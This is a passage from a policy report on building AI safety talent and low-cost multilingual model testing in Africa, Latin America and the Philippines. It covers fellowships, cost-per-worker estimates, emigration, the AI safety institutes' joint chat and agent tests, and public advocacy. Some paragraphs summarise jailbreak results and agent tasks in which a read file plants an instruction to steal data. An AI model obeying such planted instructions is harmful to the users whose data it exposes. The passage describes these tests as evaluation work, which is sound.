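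The positions included Anthropic's fellowship, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from it. Another was Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship, which YouthHubAfrica describes as a three-to-six-month placement with a safety organisation, following a four-to-six-week selection process. Reaching the later stages of either is a good result for someone who has just attended a one-week camp, though the camp might have picked two people who were already good enough to get that far without it.

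Six participants worked on building a local community, four at the University of the Witwatersrand and two at Stellenbosch. The report describes this work as founding the first university AI safety groups. Two more participants took part in evaluation work for Britain's AI Security Institute through a group in Cape Town. The student groups are probably the camp's most useful result for South Africa, because they can keep recruiting after the visitors leave.

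The organisers also asked participants before and after the camp what stood in their way. The number who worried about lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, and the number unsure of their career path fell from 11 to 8. But the number worried about funding rose from 5 (20%) to 10 (40%). A week of lessons could not provide paid work, and participants may have become more worried about funding as they learned how few careers in the field pay.

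With groups this small, one person's answer changes a result by four percentage points. The percentages imply about 25 answers to the questions on barriers, one more than there were participants, and only 18 to some questions on satisfaction. Respondents rated the camp 4.71 out of 5, but people who disliked it may have skipped the form. Nobody surveyed similar students who did not attend, so the report cannot show how many of the eight would have applied anyway.

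Condor Camp and a similar fellowship in Mexico City have since wound down, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*. The largest community in the region is now in Buenos Aires. It has a couple of hundred members, holds weekly workshops and offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Unlike a one-week camp, the group is still there for students months after they become interested.

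### WhiteBox Research in Manila

Three people founded WhiteBox Research in Manila in 2023. They chose to teach one subject in depth, mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. They thought it would suit beginners because experiments give quick feedback.

WhiteBox accepted 13 of the 53 people who applied to the first cohort, with an average age of 21. They trained for two months in early 2024, and ten went on to a three-month research phase. The programme took 10 to 15 hours a week, mostly in eight-hour Saturday sessions, so participants could keep up a degree or a weekday job. Anyone who finished received 10,000 pesos (about $178), or less than a dollar an hour, so a student who has to earn money on Saturdays could hardly afford to take part.

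WhiteBox raised about $72,500 in late 2023, or roughly $5,600 per participant, mostly from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund. In September 2024 the same fund approved another $93,200 for a second cohort, according to Tan, one of the founders.

WhiteBox set most of its goals in advance in two Manifund proposals, one in 2023 and one in mid-2024, and assigned probabilities to the later goals. The table shows progress on these goals as of July 2024, halfway through the research phase.

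| Goal | Position in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| 50 applicants and 12 participants | Met, with 53 and 13 |
| At least third place in a research hackathon | Met, when four fellows came third in one on security evaluations |
| Three people able to do serious interpretability research within nine months | Dropped in favour of one fellow winning a place on an outside research fellowship by the end of 2024, which the team thought 75% likely |
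| Substantial progress on four open research problems by the end of September | Under way, 54% likely |
| Four fellows spending ten hours a week on alignment study or interpretability by the end of 2024 | Under way, 79% likely |

WhiteBox made its third goal easier twice. In spring 2024 the goal required fellows to win a full-time outside fellowship, but by summer a half-time one was enough. Still, WhiteBox counted a fellowship only if the fellow would not have won it without the programme, and few organisers commit to such a strict test beforehand.

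The hackathon result is the best evidence in the table, because outsiders judged it. (A WhiteBox staff member also won first place in another hackathon, but only one of his two teammates was a fellow.) Five fellows were then invited to do research with the hackathons' organiser, Apart Research. The other evidence is weaker because it doesn't measure whether participants can do research. Ten of the 13 participants rated the training 9.5 out of 10 on average, and the average participant went from "neutral" about a safety career to ranking it among their top three plans.

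Renan Araujo, who directed the first $12,000 to WhiteBox, expected finding experienced mentors to be the main difficulty. WhiteBox found three from outside and asked each to spend about 45 minutes a week with one or two fellows, or roughly ten hours over the research phase. Mentoring takes little of any one researcher's time, and much of it can happen online, but a new group has to know whom to ask.

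### The Cape Town fellowship

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026, focused on how AI systems and people can cooperate without harmful conflict or collusion. More than 1,000 people applied and the organisers accepted ten, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

Each place cost about $20,500. The budget on Manifund allocates 46% of that to the fellow's stipend, 10% to accommodation, 9% to research managers and 2% to computing. The computing share is $410, compared with $12,000 for a MATS fellow, though the cloud company Lambda also provided computing. The organisers thought 12 to 15 fellows would be ideal, but they had enough money for six when they began appealing for funds. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised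 12 places.

That appeal gave several reasons for choosing Cape Town. It is cheaper than Britain or the United States, it is open to researchers who struggle to get visas for those countries, and a programme there could help Africans into the field and shape an African research agenda. The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Attracting researchers from abroad can conflict with helping Africans into the field, because a Swiss fellow helps to make Cape Town an international centre but takes a place that could have gone to someone from Malawi.

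At the closing event, more than 80 guests heard about projects such as Omer Abead's benchmark, which tests whether an AI agent can identify when sharing private information is appropriate. In March, the organiser, AI Safety South Africa, also held a workshop with the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, where other local researchers presented work on safety and governance.

The foundation published an impact report on the fellowship, but only a few months have passed since April, and a fair count of how many fellows stay in the field will have to wait until 2027 at least. Cape Town also has a second programme, where about 20 researchers will spend November 2026 to February 2027 on $3,000 a month, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*. It is open to people from all countries and is mainly for those who have a PhD or are close to one, so Cape Town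 could become an important place for AI safety without training many South Africans.

### The cost of one more safety worker

The price of a place is a poor guide to value for money, because some fellows leave the field and others would have entered it without help. A better measure is the cost per added worker:

cost per added worker = *C* / (*p* × *q*)

Here *C* is the cost per fellow, *p* is the share of fellows who stay in AI safety, and *q* is the share of those who stay who would not have entered the field anyway. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for Cape Town, but suppose they are 0.5 and 0.4. The cost per additional worker is then $20,500 / (0.5 × 0.4), or $102,500. At that rate, ten fellows cost $205,000 and add two workers to the field.

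| Share who stay (*p*) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $683,000 | $342,000 | $171,000 | $114,000 |
| 0.5 | $410,000 | $205,000 | $102,500 | $68,000 |
| 0.8 | $256,000 | $128,000 | $64,000 | $43,000 |

The answer varies sixteenfold, and the evidence does not narrow it much. A value of 0.8 is probably near the top of the range for *p*. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but it chooses from a very strong pool, and it warns in its analysis of a 2025 survey that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

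BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives the most useful figures for *q*. BlueDot made 342 offers for its online course, at about £440 per student. By early 2024, 123 of those people worked more or less full time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so at the start. Twenty of the 123 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course. If all 20 entered the field because of the course, *q* is 20/123, or 0.16, and each added worker cost about £7,500.

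This cost isn't comparable with Cape Town's higher one, because some of the 20 probably went on to camps and fellowships, which could count the same people as their own successes. If producing one researcher required a course, a camp and a fellowship, the cost is the sum of all three, and adding up their successes would count that researcher three times.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of getting people into the field sooner when they would have entered anyway. BlueDot thinks its course did this for the other 85 newcomers. If the Cape Town fellows who would have entered anyway each start a year earlier, and a year is worth a tenth of a career, the cost per added worker falls from $102,500 to about $89,000. It would fall further for someone who expects the next few years to matter most.

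A cohort's results also depend on luck. If each of ten fellows has a 20% chance of becoming an added worker, there is an 11% chance that the fellowship adds nobody and a 12% chance that it adds four or more. A funder who judged the Cape Town programme by its first cohort could easily close a good one or expand a poor one.

### Talented people who would have succeeded anyway

Programmes that choose the strongest applicants tend to have a low *q*. Cape Town's applicants included people who had already published at leading AI conferences, and many had other options. A programme that takes less obvious candidates will probably keep fewer of them, but a larger share of those who stay will owe their careers to it. In the table, a programme that keeps 30% of its fellows and has a *q* of 0.6 costs about the same per added worker as one that keeps 50% and has a *q* of 0.4.

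A student in Lusaka who can't get a visa has fewer alternatives than one in London, so *q* may be higher for programmes in poor countries. This guess is sensible but has hardly any data behind it. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 well-known programmes, not including Condor Camp, WhiteBox or the Cape Town fellowship. None of the 17 had published a comparison group or fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, and only two reported survey response rates. Programmes that discuss what would have happened without them rely on asking participants.

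Her remedy is to compare the last people a programme accepted with the first people it turned down. Selectors cannot reliably tell these two groups apart, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. Organisers already have the scores and could often use public profiles to check who works in AI safety eighteen months later. However, they would need a proper legal basis for using the applications this way.

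If half the Cape Town fellows were in the field by then, compared with 30% of the near misses, *q* would be 0.4. But comparing ten fellows with thirty near misses would give a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. Pooling several programmes to get 200 people in each group would reduce that to about nine points, so small programmes would have to share their data.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a grant-maker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on severe global risks or seemed likely to do so. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the foundation was funding, and 25% named a university group. These results are encouraging, especially since university groups are cheap, but the survey left out people who attended the same groups and then did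 something else, so it can't show how many there were.

Even a perfect estimate of *q* would not show whether a graduate's employer could have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, managers and grant-makers. If so, one more junior researcher on the international job market adds little. A ministry in Accra that wants to test a chatbot in Twi gets less help from this surplus, because few of these people speak the language.

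In the discussion under her article, someone replying for MATS wrote that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. They opposed choosing among good applicants at random, because a slightly weaker cohort could be a serious loss when AI may match human abilities within a few years. That is a reason not to run the experiment, but checking what last year's narrowly rejected applicants went on to do would not weaken any cohort.

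Rapid progress in AI could also make the courses less useful. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving article guesses that half the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The grant-maker replies that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. The worry applies less to someone learning to run a ministry's tests, because the ministry will still need a person it trusts to read the results.

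### Graduates who go into capabilities work

Training can also backfire if graduates go on to make AI more powerful rather than safer. Safety and capabilities research require overlapping skills, and frontier developers pay well. Because of this risk, WhiteBox refused to support anyone planning to do capabilities research, but it could not control what its fellows did five years later.

In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, only three alumni of the earlier full programmes said they were working on capabilities. One described this work as "Alignment and pretraining", which shows how blurred the boundary between safety and capabilities is. A later comment from MATS gives a less reassuring ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities.

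If the Cape Town fellowship had the same ratio, with half its fellows in safety, about 6% would be in capabilities. If the fellowship had led all of that 6% into capabilities work, each would have to do more than three times as much harm as an added safety worker does good before the programme did more harm than good. The commenter from MATS thinks one new safety researcher makes up for ten or even a hundred new capabilities researchers. He may be right, since far fewer people work on safety, but nobody can measure this, and MATS has an interest in the answer.

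Averages may also miss the cases that matter most. Another commenter argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew partly out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, and that those efforts may have done more harm than good so far. The grant-maker replies that the same efforts created the movement that now works on these risks, and that AI now receives so much money that a few extra recruits will hardly speed up its development. This reply is more convincing for a camp in Johannesburg than for one in San Francisco, because a South African student is unlikely to found the next frontier developer and would be one of thousands of employees if she joined an existing one.

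### Who loses when a graduate emigrates

*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* concludes that the region's training pipeline mostly sends people out of the region. This pattern extends beyond AI safety. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad.

If a Ghanaian bank engineer completes a fellowship and takes a job at a safety institute in London, Ghana loses her taxes and the public money spent on her degree. It also loses someone who could have tested chatbots in Twi, but only if a Ghanaian employer would have paid her to do that. Otherwise she would probably have stayed at her bank, and Ghana loses her work there instead. The loss is smaller if she sends money home or teaches younger Ghanaians online, and it might become a gain if she returns with experience she could not have got in Accra.

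Her move improves global safety if she does the London job better than the next candidate would have. If the two are equally good, the institute gains nothing and nobody runs the tests in Twi, so emigration can be a loss for the world as well as for Ghana. But if she was about to leave for an ordinary software job in Berlin, Ghana lost nothing because of the fellowship.

The government of Ghana has to care where graduates work, even if foreign donors do not. If only 30% of added workers stay in their own country, the cost in the earlier example rises from $102,500 per added worker to about $342,000 per added worker who stays. A finance ministry should therefore welcome a foundation's offer to pay for such a fellowship, but be reluctant to pay for one itself unless there is a job at the end.

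Training for governance work may keep more people at home, because local ministries, courts and law firms already employ people and don't require foreign citizenship. A newer programme in Metro Manila, AI Safety Diliman's governance accelerator, had its first participants study AI in Philippine law, labour and public debate, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026).

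Technical graduates need someone to create jobs for them. Foreign foundations could, but *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* puts the main funder's spending on safety training and organisations in the region at about $800,000, and national science councils there have no dedicated AI safety budget. Depending on one or two donors is also risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, related funding disappeared and organisers cancelled outreach across the region. A post at a regulator or a university would be safer. The $102,500 that might add one worker somewhere in the world would pay a tester in Accra $20,000 a year for five years.

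## Technical safety research without a frontier laboratory

A tester in Accra on $20,000 a year can find out how a model behaves in Twi, but she can't train a frontier model or look inside a closed one. How much other safety research she could do depends partly on money but mostly on the kind of access she has to models.

### What different kinds of research cost

A lot of useful work needs only a laptop and an account with a model provider. Companies charge for access by the token, a short piece of text that is often less than a word. Ireri and colleagues put the price of the strongest closed models in early 2026 at $10 or more per million tokens of output. At $10 per million, 300 answers of 500 tokens each would cost a researcher $1.50. Models often need more tokens for poorly supported languages, but even five times as many would cost $7.50.

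Ireri and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At their own price, 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 would cover that many every month for a year. Input tokens and extra models would add to the cost, but for most small tests the graders' time will cost far more than the model.

Research that retrains a model or examines its internal computations needs the model's weights. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) examined whether safety training carries over to languages it leaves out. The study gave four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese. One rented data-centre chip can run a model of that size. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 chip-hours, which would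 cost $40–60 at $2–3 an hour, to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu.

Researchers need a company's cooperation to answer some questions, such as whether an unreleased model is dangerous or whether a closed model's internal workings match its stated reasoning. Such access is becoming more common, though companies choose who gets it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) describes commitments by key companies to let evaluators see their operations.

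| What the researcher needs | Example | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop and paid access to a model | 300 questions in Twi | Under $10 in fees, plus the graders' time |
| An open-weight model and modest computing power | Safety training for a model with eight billion parameters | Probably tens to hundreds of dollars in rented chips |
| Privileged access to a frontier model | Testing a model before its release | The company's consent and a specialist team (the average safety institute spends $10 million a year) |

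### Why local testers have an advantage

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from maternal health that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. An English-speaking woman in labour says that her waters have broken, but the equivalent phrase in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot that relied on a literal translation could miss an emergency. A Malawian midwife would immediately notice this mistake, which an engineer in San Francisco might never think to test for.

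There are far more such phrases than people looking for them. Africa has over 2,000 documented languages, but the Masakhane African Language Hub works on only about 50. A Brookings essay from early 2025 suggests that African researchers could specialise in tests that developers need but can't easily do themselves, and trade the results for access to models.

Speaking a local language is not much of an advantage by itself, because a company can hire speakers over the internet. *BabelSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests in 13 language settings, recruited graders by first language and paid them $12 an hour. Knowledge of local conditions is harder to buy. A Ghanaian nurse knows which questions her colleagues ask and which drugs are out of stock, and a Kenyan fraud investigator knows how this year's mobile-money scams work.

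### Building a test in another language

A tester must first choose the tasks. Reusing a published English set is quick and makes the results comparable with others, but the questions may not suit the country. One set in an international test of ten languages included questions about Japanese media figures, which are of little use for assessing risks in Nairobi. Writing new questions with nurses or police takes longer. Either way, the set should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a set of only harmful requests.

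The next step is translation. Most teams have a native speaker correct a software-generated draft, which can be a lot of work. When a Canadian team translated safety questions into Cantonese, the software kept switching to Mandarin. The team also had to choose which jurisdiction's laws the answers should assume, and under Canadian law some of the questions no longer described anything malicious.

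Then native speakers grade the answers against written rules. The rules need to cover awkward cases, such as an answer that begins with a warning but then helps with the crime. Graders also need a separate label for gibberish, because an inability to produce a coherent sentence isn't evidence that the model is safe.

Finally, the tester checks whether the graders agree with one another. The share of matching labels can mislead. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers as safe. They would agree on 82% of answers by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so matching on 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

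κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The same measure can show whether software is fit to replace human graders. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded about 60,000 answers, and 18 bilingual people checked 3,000 of them. The kappa was 0.64. That is decent agreement, and it let the team avoid paying people to read every answer, but it leaves enough errors that a ministry shouldn't reject a supplier based on the software's grades alone.

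Graders find it easier to recognise a dangerous question than a dangerous answer. In the BabelSafe study, individual graders agreed with the software's labels on 88.1% of the basic questions but only 72.6% of the answers. Ten people graded each item, for a total of 10,400 judgements across the 13 language settings. If each took a minute, wages came to about $2,100. A single-language project could pay three or four graders per answer for much less.

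### The joint tests

The largest experiments of this kind come from the international network of AI safety institutes that Kenya belongs to. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network has ten members and finished its first guide to best practice in July 2026. Kenya is the only African member and the only low-resource country. (Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Africa had no dedicated safety institute, but the network already counted Kenya's as one.)

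The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Chat test, early 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cybersecurity |
| Languages | Included Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine |
| Models | One | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open one |
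| Kenya's part | None documented | Graded the Kiswahili answers and analysed them | Wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and graded Kiswahili |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the chat test. The institutes tested two models with up to 699 questions per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

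Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English scores. The models handled jailbreaks worst. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points in the same category of harm, so a Kenyan buyer's choice of model could matter more than the general gap between Kiswahili and English.

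These results only partly support the idea that models are less safe in languages with little training data. The models still did badly on jailbreaks in Japanese, which has plenty of data. On privacy, they were weak in English, where one model scored about 8 points below its best result in another language and the other scored 14 points below.

Singapore's red-teaming challenge showed a clearer gap. Participants from nine countries tried to make models misbehave in ten Asia-Pacific languages, and they succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

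Agents are harder to test because they act as well as talk. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language in which a model could use simulated tools, such as email or a bank transfer. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing an instruction to steal data. Depending on the language, the larger of the two models tested passed 33% to 57% of tasks, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

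Not every failure means that an agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, and it failed some innocent tasks because it misused a tool. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong for technical reasons. With 156 tasks, a score near 40% also has a margin of error of about eight points, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Agents scored slightly better in English overall, but Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern between languages when they looked at individual models and risks.

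The software graders did worse on agents too. Their grades differed from people's on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the chat test, the software's grades had differed from Kenyan graders' on no more than 5% of answers. A grader that works for Kiswahili conversation can evidently fail on agents working in Kiswahili, so each new kind of test needs its own human check.

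Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, warn against assuming that Kiswahili is covered just because Kenya's national institute has tested it. The agent tasks concerned fraud and leaks, which fall outside all six of the paper's categories of harm. The chat test did cover some harmful content, but on two models that are now out of date.

### Who runs the tests

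Kenya's role grew between the second and third tests, but Singapore still ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and wrote the scoring tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division of labour leaves Kenya dependent. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent test without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one of them with no record of running a model. The published documents do not give Kenya's institute a right to rerun the test when a new model comes out.

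Wealth does not fully explain this. Canada is rich, yet it also has no record of running models in any of the three tests, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports might leave out some of the smaller participants' work. Still, if Kenya wants to check next year's models on its own schedule, its staff need practice in running a test from start to finish. Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including the scoring.

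Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, and rated the independence of the African teams as high in only two. One was Sunbird, and the other was a South African team that studied how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, using university hardware and paid cloud accounts with no outside funding. Neither was a safety project, but they show what a small budget can cover. The rating is partly circular, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, relying on a company's free computing credits is a practical problem, because the credits expire and the company may not renew them for a team that embarrasses it.

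### Testing with little money, connectivity or staff

Ireri and colleagues recommend that a team with little money spend some time deciding what to test. They suggest starting from past events, such as health emergencies or power failures in the region, and asking how AI might have made them worse. This takes only desk research. The team then imagines a few plausible futures and looks more closely only at risks that could cross the threshold for severe harm.

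The testing software can be free. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a toolkit that lets a researcher write a test once and repeat it on different models. Ireri and colleagues also suggest letting a small, cheap model handle most of the material and sending only difficult cases to an expensive one. This saves money but is risky in the languages that matter most here, because a small model may misclassify Kiswahili answers and discard ones that a person would have found dangerous. Teams using this method should have native speakers read a random sample of what the small model discarded.

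They also suggest compressing open models to run on consumer hardware. This works for medium-sized models. One with 70 billion parameters shrinks to about 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and Ireri and colleagues price a suitable machine at $4,500–9,000. The largest models are far too big for such a machine even when compressed. Compression can also change a model's behaviour, so the team should repeat any worrying result on the full version.

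People who never go online can still be harmed if a foreign organisation uses AI to make decisions about them, or if a radio presenter reads out AI-written propaganda. Testers can learn about such cases by holding workshops in person. They should also test how systems behave on unreliable connections, for example by cutting the connection while a chatbot is halfway through giving a nurse a dosing instruction.

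If there are few AI specialists, Ireri and colleagues would divide the work between two groups, neither of which needs the other's training. People who know the models, possibly abroad, estimate what a model can do, and local doctors, engineers or conflict analysts estimate what would happen if somebody used it to do that.

One recommendation for countries with weak institutions is to trace who is supposed to step in when a system goes wrong and what could prevent them from doing so. Sub-Saharan African countries have 87 blackouts a year on average, according to Brookings, so a safeguard that depends on a supervisor watching a screen will sometimes fail. When it does, the system should stop safely by itself.

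A thorough local test may take so long that the ministry signs the contract before it is finished. A rough test of 300 questions completed before the signing is more useful than an excellent one completed a year later.

### What closed models rule out

Outsiders who can only send questions to a model have to infer its dangers from its answers. They can't tell whether it has a hidden ability, and the company can change the model before anyone repeats the test. None of the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one. The projects' results came too late to affect the decision to release.

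That seriously limits research into deception or loss of control. It matters much less for the nurses' chatbot, because the ministry wants to know how the released product answers nurses, and the most direct way to find out is to ask it questions.

Getting more access depends partly on trust. According to the Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher with the ILINA Program, said that requests for model access from researchers like him meet with scepticism. A record of careful published tests might help, though so far this is only a hope.

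An engineer in Tokyo who works on model evaluation for the Japanese government said in 2026 that ambitious technical agendas, such as understanding models' internals, are barely practical, because most of the techniques don't scale to current models and the best models are closed. He would rather see Asian countries specialise in checking deployed systems.

He is probably right about how a poor country should spend its public money, but foreign foundations could still fund technical safety research there, and the research can be cheap if it uses small open models. His argument doesn't count against testing in local languages, which is close to what he recommends.

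### If AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of research, and they are well suited to much of the work of building tests. An AI agent can write the software, draft the translations and grade the answers overnight. A country that spends five years training evaluation engineers may find that AI agents available by subscription can do most of their work.

This lowers the cost of testing for small teams, which need fewer engineers than they did two years ago. It also helps the companies, which could generate tests in Twi without hiring anyone in Ghana, but they can't generate proof that the tests are right. The software graders in the joint tests did worst in some of the languages with the fewest human checkers. Newer models probably grade better, but someone has to compare their grades with those of native speakers before a ministry relies on them.

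That comparison might take a few hundred answers each time a new grader comes out. So people who know the language and the clinic would have lasting work, though perhaps not very many of them. A low-resource country would do better to train nurses and fraud investigators to grade answers than to train many programmers to build test software.

### Do open-weight models even out access?

Once a laboratory in Nairobi has downloaded a model's open weights, no company can withdraw the model, change it without notice or object to what the laboratory publishes. The researchers can also study the model's internals and let others repeat their work.

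Access to computing power remains unequal. A Brookings essay cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1% had a graphics processor on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, which according to the essay bought two hours a day on an older chip. Prices have since fallen to $2–3 an hour for a newer chip, so the same budget would now buy 11 to 17 hours a day.

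Even the largest open models are affordable for short projects. The leading one needs nearly forty H100s, which together cost $80–120 an hour to rent, and a careful team could run a useful test in a day. Retraining a model of that size would cost far more. A university might therefore test the largest models occasionally and do its experiments on small ones.

Access to open models also depends on developers continuing to release them, and the Brookings essay points out that OpenAI and Mistral both became less open over time. A result on an open model may not apply to a closed product, which has different training and extra filters. Poor countries can use open models to learn and to check the models that their own firms install, but not to find out what the most capable systems can do.

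### Who acts on a finding in Nairobi or Manila

A developer may fix a fault simply because someone reports it. In February 2026, leading companies agreed in the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. But no one can compel them to fix a fault that appears in Kiswahili. At the summit session that Digital Watch recorded, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

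The buyer has more power, provided the results name the product. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the chat test but did not say which one got which score, and Seah and colleagues did not name either of their models. A Kenyan health official who read that two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili would not know which to avoid. Anonymity may make it easier for institutes to cooperate with companies, but it makes the results nearly useless for procurement.

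Kenya could find the answer itself because Singapore published the questions. Running a full set of 699 questions through a new model would cost about $3.50 in output fees at the price above. If two people each spent three minutes on every answer, the work would take 70 hours in total and cost $840 at BabelSafe's rate of pay. For less than $1,000 per model, the institute could give every ministry in Nairobi a ranking that names the models.

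A researcher in Manila has no such institute because the Philippines isn't in the network. None of the joint tests in 2025 covered a Philippine language. One possible partner is the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research organisations from India, Africa and Brazil launched at the February summit. It plans multilingual benchmarks, an evaluation of AI for health workers and guidelines for turning such results into purchasing rules. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding institutions, warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

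The researcher could also send the finding to the EU's AI Office if the same fault could cause harm in Europe. A finding about a fault that affects only Filipinos will probably matter only if a Philippine hospital, bank or agency is about to buy the model. The researcher should find that buyer before she writes her questions, and ask what result would make it choose a different supplier.

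## Public advocacy and its risks

A researcher who finds a fault in a model can take it to the public or to an official she knows, even if no hospital or agency is about to buy the model. Such advocacy includes teaching the public about AI, campaigning for a policy, and privately persuading officials. These three activities change a government's conduct in different ways, and a message that works for one may fail for another.

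### How each activity could change a rule

Suppose the health ministry has put its chatbot into 1,000 clinics without telling nurses to check the doses it suggests. A radio series could teach patients that the advice comes from software that makes mistakes. For this to change the ministry's policy, some patients would have to ask for a check, complain when the nurse refused, and reach somebody who counts complaints, and any of these steps could fail. But teaching patients helps even if the ministry never reacts, because a patient who gets the nurse to look up a dose is safer the same day.

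A campaign begins with a demand, such as "no dose without a nurse's check". People can support it without understanding AI, because they know what a wrong dose can do. Once the organisers have supporters, they need press coverage, then a minister who expects to lose votes by ignoring them. That last step fails where ministers do not depend on votes, and in some of those countries the organisers would risk arrest.

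Advocates can also persuade officials privately instead of campaigning in public. If the official who writes the chatbot contract agrees to add a sentence, the rule can change in an afternoon. This approach suits a country where few people know about AI, but the next official or lobbyist can undo the change, as with written submissions to ministries.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a technology entrepreneur, argues for the slower public routes. It says that organised voters keep a safeguard in place after it passes, as parents have done for Britain's Online Safety Act. The author concedes that a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect on policy, but replies that money wins only while an issue is obscure. AI may stay obscure for years in a country where many voters have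 never heard of it.

### How much South Africans know

At a February 2026 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance said that 75% of South Africans know very little about AI. The published figure is 73%, which combines the 37% of respondents who had never heard of AI with the 36% who had heard of it but knew very little, according to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025).

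The sample is good. Fieldworkers interviewed more than 3,000 people over 16 in all nine provinces, in each person's preferred official language. The questions were part of the 2024/25 round of a nationally representative survey that South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council has run since 2003 (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the hype*). A sample of this size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the difference between 73% and 75% hardly matters. The age of the data matters more, because some of these people have probably used a chatbot since the survey.

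The answers also measure whether people know the term, not whether AI affects them. A man whose bank used an algorithm to refuse him a loan could easily be among the 37%.

A newer survey, *South African AI Users Report Frequent Use but Uneven Safety Habits* (2026), gives a very different impression. The security company Kaspersky surveyed 364 people online who already used AI, and 83% of them used it several times a week or more. Because the survey included only AI users, it doesn't measure how many South Africans use AI. A campaigner who read only this survey would badly overestimate what the public knows.

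Nearly 47% of South Africans in the national survey thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way. Those who worried mentioned scams, data privacy, harmful content reaching children and losing work to machines. They also wanted limits on AI that cares for patients without supervision, which is close to the dosing campaign's demand. Only 4% of respondents had learned about AI through formal education and 2% through work, while most information came from social media. A school curriculum would therefore miss most of the people an educator needs to reach.

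### Which messages move people

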